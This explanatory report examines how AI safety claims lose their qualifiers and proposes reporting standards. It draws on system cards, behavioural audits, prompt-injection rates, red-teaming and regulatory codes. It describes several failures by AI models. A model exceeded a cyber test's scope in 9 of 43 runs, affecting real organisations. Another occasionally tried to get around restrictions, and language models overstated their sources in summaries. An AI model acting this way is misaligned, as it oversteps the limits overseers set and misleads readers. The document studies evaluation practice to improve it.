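In everyday use, "certified" usually means that an authority has approved a product or person as a whole, as with a certified electrician. Readers may therefore assume that a certified classifier is robust on every input. Cullen and colleagues called for studies of how users understand such guarantees, but direct studies are still hard to find.

The closest evidence comes from medicine and psychology. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) studied *generics*, which are statements about a whole category that don't specify how many of its members they cover. One example is that a vaccine "is safe, well tolerated, and immunogenic in newborn infants". The study showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Different participants saw each conclusion as a generic, in the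 past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "suggests". They rated how credible it was and how widely it applied, from only the people studied to all people.

Laypeople rated the generics as broader and more credible than most scientists did, and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, rated them higher still. A scientist may therefore write "is safe" with the trial's limits in mind, and a lay reader may take it to cover everyone. "The model refuses dangerous requests" is also a generic, since it could refer to some, most or all such requests. The study didn't include statements about AI, so it only indirectly supports the worry that people read AI safety claims too broadly.

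### Averages over many kinds of input

Adding a number doesn't solve the problem if that number is an average over very different inputs. An average pass rate, like the average certified radius, doesn't show which inputs fail.

In the executive summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model "maintained high harmless response rates" on single harmful requests. Without the extra instructions that Anthropic's chat product adds, the rate was 96.34% averaged over 16 policy areas and seven languages, the lowest of the five Claude models compared. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 97.46%, so Opus 5 gave harmful help about 44% more often (3.66% of the time compared with 2.54%).

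According to the body of the card, the gap came mainly from requests about illegal substances and disordered eating. For example, the model sometimes gave users personal numeric targets in conversations about disordered eating. A clinic choosing a chatbot for patients with disordered eating would need the rate for that topic, and couldn't work it out from the overall figure.

The length of the conversation mattered even more for suicide and self-harm. Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 99.28% of single prompts that might indicate risk, but behaved appropriately throughout only 69% (±9 percentage points) of longer conversations. When the model was given the chat product's instructions, the figures were 100% and 90%. The longer test is stricter, because one bad reply can make a whole conversation fail and the simulated users follow a script designed to test the model. Even so, the 99.28% would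 badly mislead someone who expected distressed users to talk to the model for an hour.

### One claim on its way to the press

The same card shows how a claim can lose its conditions when it is repeated. Anthropic tests its models with an automated behavioural audit. One AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving in a simulated scenario, and a third scores the result on several dozen dimensions. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions on about 1,600 scenarios, most of them handwritten. Opus 5 scored better overall than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, with some exceptions. For example, it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5.

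Anthropic warns in the body of the card that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. The judge scores almost every session on every dimension, so it checks a conversation about personal finance for harmful sexual content. If only one session in 100 gives a model the chance to do something harmful, and the model does it every time, its average on a scale from 1 to 10 could still be 1.09.

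Anthropic announced the model in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Constantin (2026) covered the launch for the technology site The Next Web in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*. The table traces the claim from the body of the card to that article's opening summary.

| Where the claim appears | Wording | What has gone since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Body of the card | Better overall scores than three named models, with exceptions | |
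| Executive summary | "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit" | The number and kind of scenarios, the exception about constraints, and the warning about absolute scores |
| Anthropic's announcement | The audit "found Opus 5 to be our most aligned model to date" | The model's overconfident answers and its occasional attempts to get around restrictions |
| Constantin's headline | "Anthropic says it is the most aligned model it has ever shipped" | The audit, although the line under the headline mentions it |
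| Constantin's opening summary | "is Anthropic's most aligned model to date" | Anthropic as the source of the judgement |

Every version of the claim is a comparison, and none calls Opus 5 safe. But someone who read only the last version couldn't tell that the claim came from a test, or that the company selling the model ran that test.

The words "to date" also go further than the comparison in the executive summary, which includes Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 but leaves out an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 in its card as slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour, so Opus 5 could beat Mythos 5 without beating every earlier model.

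Other outlets left out different details. Quartz credited Anthropic's internal audit, but wrote that Opus 5 had scored better than "any prior model", which readers could take to include other companies' models. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* named the audit and printed the model's score for misaligned behaviour, 2.3. A Chinese article, Huxiu's *Anthropic 发布 Claude Opus 5，性能接近 Fable 5 但价格减半* (2026), gave the score as "only 2.3" without a scale. Anthropic had warned against this kind of absolute reading.

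These omissions could affect a buyer's decision. Before publication, Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the card's alignment section. The review noted that the audit had limited coverage of settings in which the model directs other AI agents. Internal reports suggested that Opus 5 could pass on those agents' claims to users without checking them. A company planning to have Opus 5 direct other agents would need to know that, but neither the executive summary nor the announcement mentions it.

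### Summaries that broaden their sources

A single traced claim can't show how often qualifiers disappear, but studies of scientific writing give some idea. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model grade how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in abstracts and conclusions than in discussion sections. This result depends on the model's grading, but the pattern resembles the difference between the executive summary and the body of the Opus 5 card.

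Many people now read such documents through a chatbot's summary, which can broaden the claims again. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that dropped a quantity, moved from the past to the present tense, or turned a finding into advice. One abstract reported that a procedure for severely restricted blood flow in the legs "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

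Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to summarize the abstracts without further instructions, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, as did 89 of LLaMA 3.3's and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although their main analysis found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the originals. Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

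Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. These specialists were writing for other experts, and a press office might be less careful. The study judged only the wording, so other evidence may have justified some of the broader conclusions.

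Newer systems still overstate what their sources show. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched for evidence that contradicted or limited it. A judge model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. On each of four sets of questions, every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions. The share was 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

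These figures cover only the conclusions in each report, where overstatement is most likely, and they depend on the judge model. One possible cause of the overstatement is that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A system that cites a safety document without opening it will miss any qualification that appears only in the body.

### Scores from different versions of a test

Readers can also go wrong by comparing two accurate scores. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, part of an online digest of the Mythos Preview card, Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Someone who compared this with Opus 5's score of 2.3 would conclude that Anthropic's models had become worse.

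But the audit had changed in the meantime. *Section 4a* of the same digest describes 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 scenarios, compared with 3,200 sessions on 1,600 scenarios for Opus 5. As with OpenAI's replaced test suites, scores from the two versions can't show which model behaves better.

The tests have since changed again. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model to date, and that the company had broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

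### Benchmarks with unknown uses

People may also use a test for a purpose its developers never intended. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks about how they expected people to use their work and what happened in practice. Four of the developers worked in industry and one in academia, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity.

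The developers wanted safety benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and help hold companies accountable. But they often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks in these ways, or at all. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but still wasn't sure whether other developers had adopted it. For their own safety decisions, developers in industry relied on red teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks.

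Two of the five benchmark developers doubted that benchmark scores meant much. One said that a good score mainly lets a company declare its product "okay", and saw some benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. The other worried that scores could give developers "a false sense" of safety. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. The others had no plans to, although the developers knew that language, harmful behaviour and ideas of safety change, and that models may have trained on published test items.

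The interviews show that a benchmark's developers may be unable to correct a misuse because they never hear about it. They can't show how common the interviewees' views are, since Li and colleagues spoke to five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts and social media. They also aren't evidence that companies misuse benchmark scores, because the researchers recorded opinions and didn't trace how anyone used a score.

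### When it is reasonable to read beyond the data

Sticking to descriptive claims would avoid all these errors, but it would make testing useless, because a release decision is about requests that nobody has sent yet. Peters and Chin-Yee similarly argue that science advances by generalising where the evidence supports it, and that the public wants to know what a result means for them now, not only what happened to the people in the study.

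Results sometimes carry over from one kind of data to another. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports how often prompt injection attacks succeeded in three settings. The models had extended reasoning switched on and no additional safeguards.

| Model | Writing code | Operating a desktop computer | Browsing the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
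| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Someone who saw only the coding results could have correctly predicted that Opus 5 would resist attacks much better than Opus 4.8 in the other two settings. But they would probably have expected Mythos 5 to do about as well as Opus 5 in browsing, where attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5. They also couldn't have predicted the attack success rates, since attacks on Opus 5 succeeded nearly seven times as often in browsing as in coding.

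This may be partly because the attacks differed between settings, and four models from one company can't establish a general rule. The results also apply to the models alone. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, none of the browsing attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, so the 29.7% figure would not apply to a customer using the protected product.

People can reasonably extend a test result to new inputs if they can say which inputs they mean and why the system should fail on them about as often as it did in the test. A claim that one model is better than another can still hold when the test has some flaws, if both models were tested on the same version and the flaws affect them about equally. To call a system safe, someone must also decide which failures matter and how many are acceptable. The evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake could do, so a recipe site can choose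 a chatbot on weaker evidence than a crisis line can.

Extending a result beyond the test data is an error if the test left out something likely to change the system's behaviour, such as long conversations, attackers who adapt or access to real systems. It is also an error to apply an average to a group that may differ from the rest, or to read a score designed for ranking models as a failure rate.

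Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an incident in which access to real systems mattered. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

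In July 2026, Anthropic assessed the alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had already judged the risk to be very low for Fable 5, the more heavily guarded counterpart of Mythos 5. The institute published its findings on 4 August. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Nine in 43 isn't the model's rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, because few customers give a model a hacking task and an open internet connection without safeguards against hacking.

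## What do current standards require reports to say about test data?

To judge how far a safety claim extends, a reader needs to know five things about the test: where the items came from, how the tester chose them, what larger population they represent, how that population compares with the inputs the system receives in deployment, and what the result can't show. Governments and researchers have written several documents since 2025 that address some of these points, but none of the main ones fully covers all five. Developers often leave out simpler facts too, such as how many items they used.

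In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets* for datasets, which describe how people collected the data, whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set, and how well it represents that set. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, which describe a model's intended uses, its test results and the data behind those results. Today's system cards grew out of model cards, but developers decide for themselves what to put in a system card. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) outlines a possible formal standard for documenting both datasets and models.

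### Five documents and their legal force

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a legal requirement. The AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out one way to do this. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it some other way. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and DeepSeek are not listed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how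 the EU expects developers to test their models.

The other four documents have no legal force. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2, a draft covering automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST took comments until 31 March and does not appear to have published a final version. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* still linked to the draft. The Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan, wrote its document to help outside evaluators run similar tests.

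Researchers wrote the remaining two standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common record for all kinds of benchmark results, based partly on a review of 52 papers about evaluation practice. Evaluators can leave parts of the record empty.

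Many safety claims fall outside most of these documents. One example is the claim from the first section that a model "responded safely to 99% of the prompts in our test suite". The Network excludes refusal tests, along with all red teaming and any test of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. STREAM applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks. The EU code applies to "systemic risks". It names four (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and requires developers to look for others. If the 99% were a pass rate for harassment, perhaps only *Evaluation Cards* and the NIST draft would cover it, and NIST wrote that draft mainly for tests of what models can do.

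The table compares what the documents contain on each point.

| Document | Source and selection of items | Population they stand for | Match to deployment | Limits of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Description of "the tests and tasks involved", and five random samples from each evaluation | Not specified | Evaluations must have "external validity" | Conditions under which the safety justification "would no longer hold" |
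| NIST draft | Sharing of evaluation details and data | Implied by the statistical advice | External validity is a principle of test design | "Qualified claims" |
| STREAM checklist | Number and type of items, and one example | Not specified | The threat that the test relates to | Results that would disprove the conclusion |
| Evaluation Cards | How the test's developers wrote and divided the items | No heading of its own | Context and validity | No heading of its own |
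| International Network | Notes on each benchmark's content and construction | The ability measured, not a population | Conditions of use, "as far as is practical" | Interpretation is out of scope |

### Where the items came from

The EU code requires a developer to send the European Commission's AI Office a *Model Report*, which describes the tests, how the developer ran and scored them, and all results that bear on systemic risks. For each relevant evaluation, the report must also include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples are more informative than examples the developer picks, but five are too few to show what a test suite contains. A type of prompt that makes up 10% of the suite has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not appearing in any of the five.

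McCaslin and colleagues' checklist includes the number of test items, their format, an example with the model's response, and how the grading criteria were written. The summary checklist has no question about who wrote the items or why they were chosen. This matters because a test built from one chatbot's past failures makes other chatbots look better by comparison.

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring, but a developer could get one by choosing extremely hard questions. STREAM partly guards against this by requiring reports to include human scores on the same test or explain why there are none. If expert biologists also score close to zero, the model's low score is weak evidence that it couldn't help anyone.

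The name of a public benchmark isn't enough to identify the items either. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Someone who knew only the benchmark's name might compare o3's score with scores on the easier version. Reuel and colleagues address this by tracing each score through five levels. For example, they trace a report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" to its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a particular version of the benchmark, in one company's collection of benchmarks.

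The NIST draft goes further in one respect by advising evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", according to Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). With a result for every item, a reader can regroup the items and calculate a different average. For example, a hospital could look only at the medical questions, or weight each type of question by its share of the hospital's own traffic. The draft also describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

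There are good reasons to withhold some details of test data. Some test items could help people build weapons. Developers may also train on public items, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without improving performance on new questions. The Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, which would then publish a statement about what it saw. These reasons seldom justify withholding the number of items or a general account of how they were chosen.

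### What the items stand for

None of the five documents clearly requires a report to name the population that its test items represent. The International Network recommends defining the "measurement construct", the ability a test should measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. This helps, but it doesn't fully specify the estimand, because the test questions could represent everything that might appear in a graduate exam or the science questions that people actually ask chatbots. A model may do much better on one than on the other.

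The NIST draft's advice on statistics implicitly treats test items as a sample from a larger population, because it notes that other items would have produced a different score. NIST's separate report on generalized accuracy explains how to calculate that uncertainty. But the population consists of items similar to those in the benchmark, so a developer can follow the advice without considering what users will ask.

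The EU code is more demanding on this point. It requires evaluations to have *external validity*, which it defines as being "suitably calibrated for results to be used as a proxy for model behaviour" outside the test. Taken literally, this would require evidence that test results predict what happens in use. But developers "may" demonstrate external validity by, for example, documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and "the ways in which it diverges from the real-world context".

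Describing a difference between test data and real use is much easier than showing that it is harmless. A developer might write that its test suite consists of single prompts, while real users hold long conversations. That would be a useful warning, but a reader still couldn't tell whether the difference changed the results by one percentage point or thirty. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 on suicide and self-harm, results for single prompts and long conversations differed by about thirty points.

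The code also sets conditions for testing. Developers must give the model software and tools similar to those it will have in use. When they test for misuse, they must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the relevant attackers would be. These rules cover how the tester runs the model but not the mix of requests it gets. The Model Report must also explain "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used". This is the closest requirement in any of the five documents to a linking assumption, but the code doesn't require developers to connect each assumption to a particular test result.

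According to the Princeton comment, the NIST draft treats external validity as one of several principles for designing a test, alongside comparability and cost. These principles can conflict. Comparing models over several years requires a fixed set of items, but users' requests change in that time. The Network similarly limits its advice to what is practical. It suggests, for example, that a test of a customer service application should use prompts of the kind and difficulty that customers would bring. In August 2026, NIST (2026) introduced a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, for assessing AI systems' impact in the real world.

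### How far the conclusion may go

The last part of the NIST draft covers reporting qualified claims. The Princeton researchers strongly support this but think the draft should mention more qualifications. They tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

Their main concern is that an average can hide how an AI agent fails. Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 70%. The first always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has a 70% chance of success on every task. If each agent tries every task five times, the first will succeed all five times on 70% of the tasks, and the second on only about 17% (0.7⁵). A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do, but the second could fail on any task. The researchers therefore want reports to include how much results vary between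 runs of the same task and how serious the failures are. They also want claims to specify whether a person will check the agent's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent working alone.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that insurers and credentialing organisations increasingly use evaluation results, and asks NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training. The request is reasonable, given evidence that laypeople read general statements about research more broadly than most scientists do. NIST can reject both comments.

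In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues try to limit conclusions in advance by requiring reports to state which results would show that a model has a dangerous ability and which would rule it out. Reports must also give the conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong and state whether the developer registered those conditions before the test. If a developer concludes that its model can't help with biological weapons, readers should be able to see what score would have changed that conclusion. The checklist also covers notable disagreements about what the results mean. But it is designed to assess the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could get full marks for an honest description of a poor test.

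Under the EU code, unusually, a safety conclusion can expire. The developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for releasing the model would no longer hold, and update the report if one occurs. It must also update the report if the model gets new tools or new uses, if there are serious incidents or near misses, or if events "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted". A jailbreak that spreads online after release might count as such an event, because attacks in use would then differ from those in the test. For a company's most capable models, the code generally requires an update every six months even if nothing has gone wrong.

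Most of this information goes to the AI Office, not the public. Companies have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. The summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results, so a buyer may never see the five samples or the list of conditions.

A developer doesn't have to publish this summary for a model that it can show is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. Among other conditions, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks of ability. The choice of benchmarks can therefore affect whether the public gets a summary.

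### What developers report in practice

In a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful behaviour. It appears to be the Claude 2 result described in the first section, since the document reporting it was among the nine. None of the nine reported how strongly results on related prompts were correlated, so readers couldn't correct the margins of error to account for groups of similar prompts.

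Nine documents are a small sample, and some newer documents do better. For example, OpenAI gave both counts for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks in the GPT-6 Astra card. But in its cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, it didn't give the number of conversations beside the pass rates for restricted content. A developer already has these counts when it calculates a percentage, so publishing them would take almost no extra work.

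Reuel and colleagues carried out a much larger audit, of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting that someone would need to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or how randomly the model chose its words;
- the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation in their scheme;
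- only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark;
- where several organisations had reported results on the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The last two findings are worrying together because scores often disagree when more than one organisation reports them, yet nearly every pair of model and benchmark has a score from only one organisation. Developers also gave fewer details than outsiders. Where both reported the same kind of result, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6%.

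The audit covers benchmarks in general, including many that have nothing to do with safety, and the 10.7% depends on how many fields Reuel and colleagues put in their scheme. They also gathered the documentation automatically from selected catalogues, repositories and papers, so a detail published elsewhere could count as missing. The audit therefore doesn't show that developers omit 90% of what a reader needs to know about safety tests. The disagreement between organisations is harder to dismiss, although it could be measured only for the small share of results that have more than one source.

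*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes what is typically missing from reports of safety claims. Reported refusal rates typically lack the prompts, the instructions to the people who judged the answers, and the reason for the chosen threshold. For red-team summaries, according to the paper, developers almost never publish the test protocol or explain the threshold. The paper gives no counts of how often each gap occurs. One of its examples, in which a developer withholds the prompts behind a HarmBench score, fits poorly because HarmBench is a public collection.

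The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100 and found that no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model has learned to refuse harmful requests in general or only the ones in the test. The EU code mentions separating test data from training data, but only as one of many ways a developer might show that its results are accurate.

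Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims have the weakest documentation. They say researchers usually publish the code and test set behind an ordinary image recognition result, while a company may support a claim about weapons with a few paragraphs. They accept that part of this difference is justified, since photos are safer to publish than questions about pathogens, and they propose confidential review for material too dangerous to release.

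### Certified robustness and red teaming

None of the five documents specifies what a report on certified robustness should contain. A developer could follow all of them and still call a classifier "certified robust" without giving the radius, how it measured distance, or the share of test images it certified. The NIST draft's glossary defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", which doesn't distinguish a mathematical proof from a test with a few reworded prompts.

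The EU code addresses certificates indirectly. Its examples of safety measures include techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", and developers must describe the limitations of every measure they use. But the code covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, while researchers have developed most certificates for image classifiers. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

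The documents provide little more guidance on red teaming. McCaslin and colleagues treat it as separate from the benchmarks in STREAM, and the Network excludes it. The NIST draft is about automated benchmarks, though NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

The Code of Practice requires developers to test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example. Developers must also describe the access and resources they gave their own and outside testers, or have the outside testers tell the AI Office directly. Resources include time, staff and computing power, so the AI Office should learn roughly how much effort went into a red-team exercise.

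The code does not specifically require developers to list the families of attack that testers tried, count independent campaigns separately from individual prompts, or check whether the same team could find a known fault. It does list "statistical power", a test's chance of detecting a real effect, among the optional ways to show that results are sound, which is the closest it comes to the last of these. A developer could therefore report that skilled testers spent weeks on a model and found nothing, without giving the AI Office any way to judge how much evidence that null result provides.

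## How should a safety claim be worded so that its limits are visible?

A developer can state the limits of a test result in the claim itself, even where no standard requires it. A complete claim has ten parts, and leaving out any one of them makes a particular misreading more likely.

| Part of the claim | What a reader may wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|
| System version and settings | The result covers later versions, or the model without its filters |
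| Reference data and how the tester chose them | The inputs were typical, and nobody picked them with the result in mind |
| Unit counted | A share of prompts is also a share of responses, conversations or users |
| Exact counts | 99 out of 100 is as informative as 99,000 out of 100,000 |
| Scoring rule | The judge's idea of "safe" matches the reader's |
| Uncertainty | A small difference between two results is real |
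| Intended population | The result applies to everyone who might use the system |
| Linking assumption | The system will do as well in use as it did in the test |
| Date | Users and attackers still behave as they did during the test |
| Conditions that end the claim | The result holds for as long as the product is on sale |

The reference data and the intended population are easy to confuse. The reference data might be 1,000 prompts that somebody ran, while the population might be all requests from adults using the product at work. If the developer doesn't name a population, readers will assume one. A bank and a school could each take the same pass rate as a forecast for their own users.

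A safety claim that applies test results to real use should state the assumption linking the two, specifically enough that a reader could reject it. For example, a developer might write, "We expect similar results in practice because customers' requests have the same mix of languages and topics as the sample we drew in March." A customer with many Portuguese-speaking users can see that this assumption may not hold for them, which they couldn't do if the sentence stopped at "in practice." A developer that has no reason to expect similar results should say so in the claim.

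A safety claim should list the changes that would end it, because a date alone doesn't show whether the claim still holds. A result from six months ago may still hold if nothing has changed, but connecting the model to customers' email could make last week's result obsolete. The developer should write the list because it is in the best position to know which changes matter.

### Three claims rewritten

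All the numbers in the rewritten claims below are illustrative. The first replaces "Our image classifier is certified robust":

> Road-sign classifier 2.1 gives a label that is both correct and proven not to change under any alteration of size 0.5 or less (L2 distance) for 310 of 500 daylight photos (62%) and 155 of 500 foggy ones (31%). Each proof has at most a 0.1% chance of error. We drew the photos at random from those our test cars took in Germany in 2025, with no more than one photo of any sign, and ran the test on 2 March 2026. For photos from the same source, the 95% confidence intervals are 58% to 66% in daylight and 27% to 35% in fog. We offer these figures for cars on German roads, assuming their cameras and the signs they pass resemble those in our test. The proofs don't cover stickers or any other change larger than 0.5. The figures no longer apply if we retrain the classifier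 or a customer fits a different camera.

Suppose a car maker is deciding whether to keep a backup that checks each speed sign against a stored map. An engineer who reads only "certified robust" may conclude that tampering can't fool the classifier and drop the backup to save money. The full claim is a reason to keep the backup, because the classifier has no certificate for 38% of the daylight photos or 69% of the foggy ones, and no certificate covers sticker attacks. Those percentages aren't failure rates, since a photo without a certificate may still be hard to attack, but they are too high for a car maker to rely on the proofs alone.

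The second claim replaces "The model responded safely to 99% of the prompts in our test suite":

> Assistant 4.2, with its content filter on, gave acceptable answers to 990 of 1,000 single prompts (99%), but gave at least one unacceptable answer in 45 of 300 long conversations (15%). Our staff wrote the prompts in English, 100 for each of ten kinds of harm, without trying them on the assistant first. Six of the ten failures concerned self-harm. Another language model played the user in the conversations, which had 20 messages each. We ran every prompt and conversation once. An automated grader applied version 7 of our content policy and agreed with human reviewers on 192 of 200 answers. For prompts and conversations written in the same way, the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate are 0.5% to 1.8% and 11% to 20%, respectively. We built the assistant for adults at work. We haven't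 compared these tests with real requests, so neither figure estimates the failure rate in use. We finished testing on 6 March 2026. The results no longer apply if we change the model, filter or policy, or give the assistant new tools.

Given only the short claim, an accounting firm and a school district might both buy the assistant. Given the full claim, the firm may still buy it, since its staff will mostly ask about invoices. The district learns that the developer didn't have children in mind, that the assistant failed on 6 of 100 prompts about self-harm (with an upper confidence limit of about 13%), and that it failed far more often in long conversations than on single prompts. The district then has good reason to ask for a test on conversations like those its pupils would have.

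The third replaces "Our red team attacked the system for weeks and found no serious failure":

> Five outside teams each spent 80 hours trying to make assistant 4.2 explain how to produce chemical weapons, and none succeeded. Four of five similar teams found the fault in a copy we had deliberately weakened. We counted an attack as successful if it got answers to at least five of our eight questions, in as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. We hired all ten teams from security companies. They worked separately between 2 and 27 March 2026, used the public version with its filters on, and tried role play, codes, long conversations and automated attacks. If later attackers have similar skills, tools and time, the 95% upper limit on the chance that any one team succeeds is 45%. We have no evidence about better-equipped attackers. The result no longer applies if we change the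 model or its filters, or if someone publishes a new kind of jailbreak.

An executive who reads only that weeks of attacks found nothing may decide the company can stop monitoring accounts for misuse. The 45% limit should change that decision, because even if each later team had only a 10% chance of succeeding, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten teams succeeded. The full claim also shows that an attacker could have obtained answers to four of the eight questions without counting as a success.

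### Kaur's template and claims ladder

Kaur proposes a 22-field form for reporting a red-team null result. A developer would complete it once for each model and kind of harm. Some fields record what the tester did and the exact numbers of trials and failures. Others give the strength of the evidence, including the upper limit on the failure rate and how often the same procedure finds harm in unsafe and in acceptable models. The developer would also report how far the test prompts differ from each part of the deployment traffic, and how often new kinds of attack succeed.

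In the last field, the developer states whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out. If so, Kaur wants the developer to name the other evidence it is relying on, rather than build a larger benchmark.

Another field is for the strongest claim the test supports. The developer finds this claim in a table Kaur calls the *claims ladder*, which lists how many prompts a system must pass, without a failure, before the developer may make each claim.

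| Permitted claim | Prompts needed if the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a calculated limit, with 95% confidence | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds that the system is unsafe have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A system this unsafe would pass the test less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
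| The odds that it is unsafe have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds that it is unsafe have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The rows about odds compare a system that fails at the unacceptable rate with one that fails half as often. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100 and a chatbot passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, its developer may report a tenfold fall in the odds that the chatbot fails at that rate. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 10,000, the developer may report only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 174. Kaur wants developers to publish that limit instead of writing that they observed no harmful outputs.

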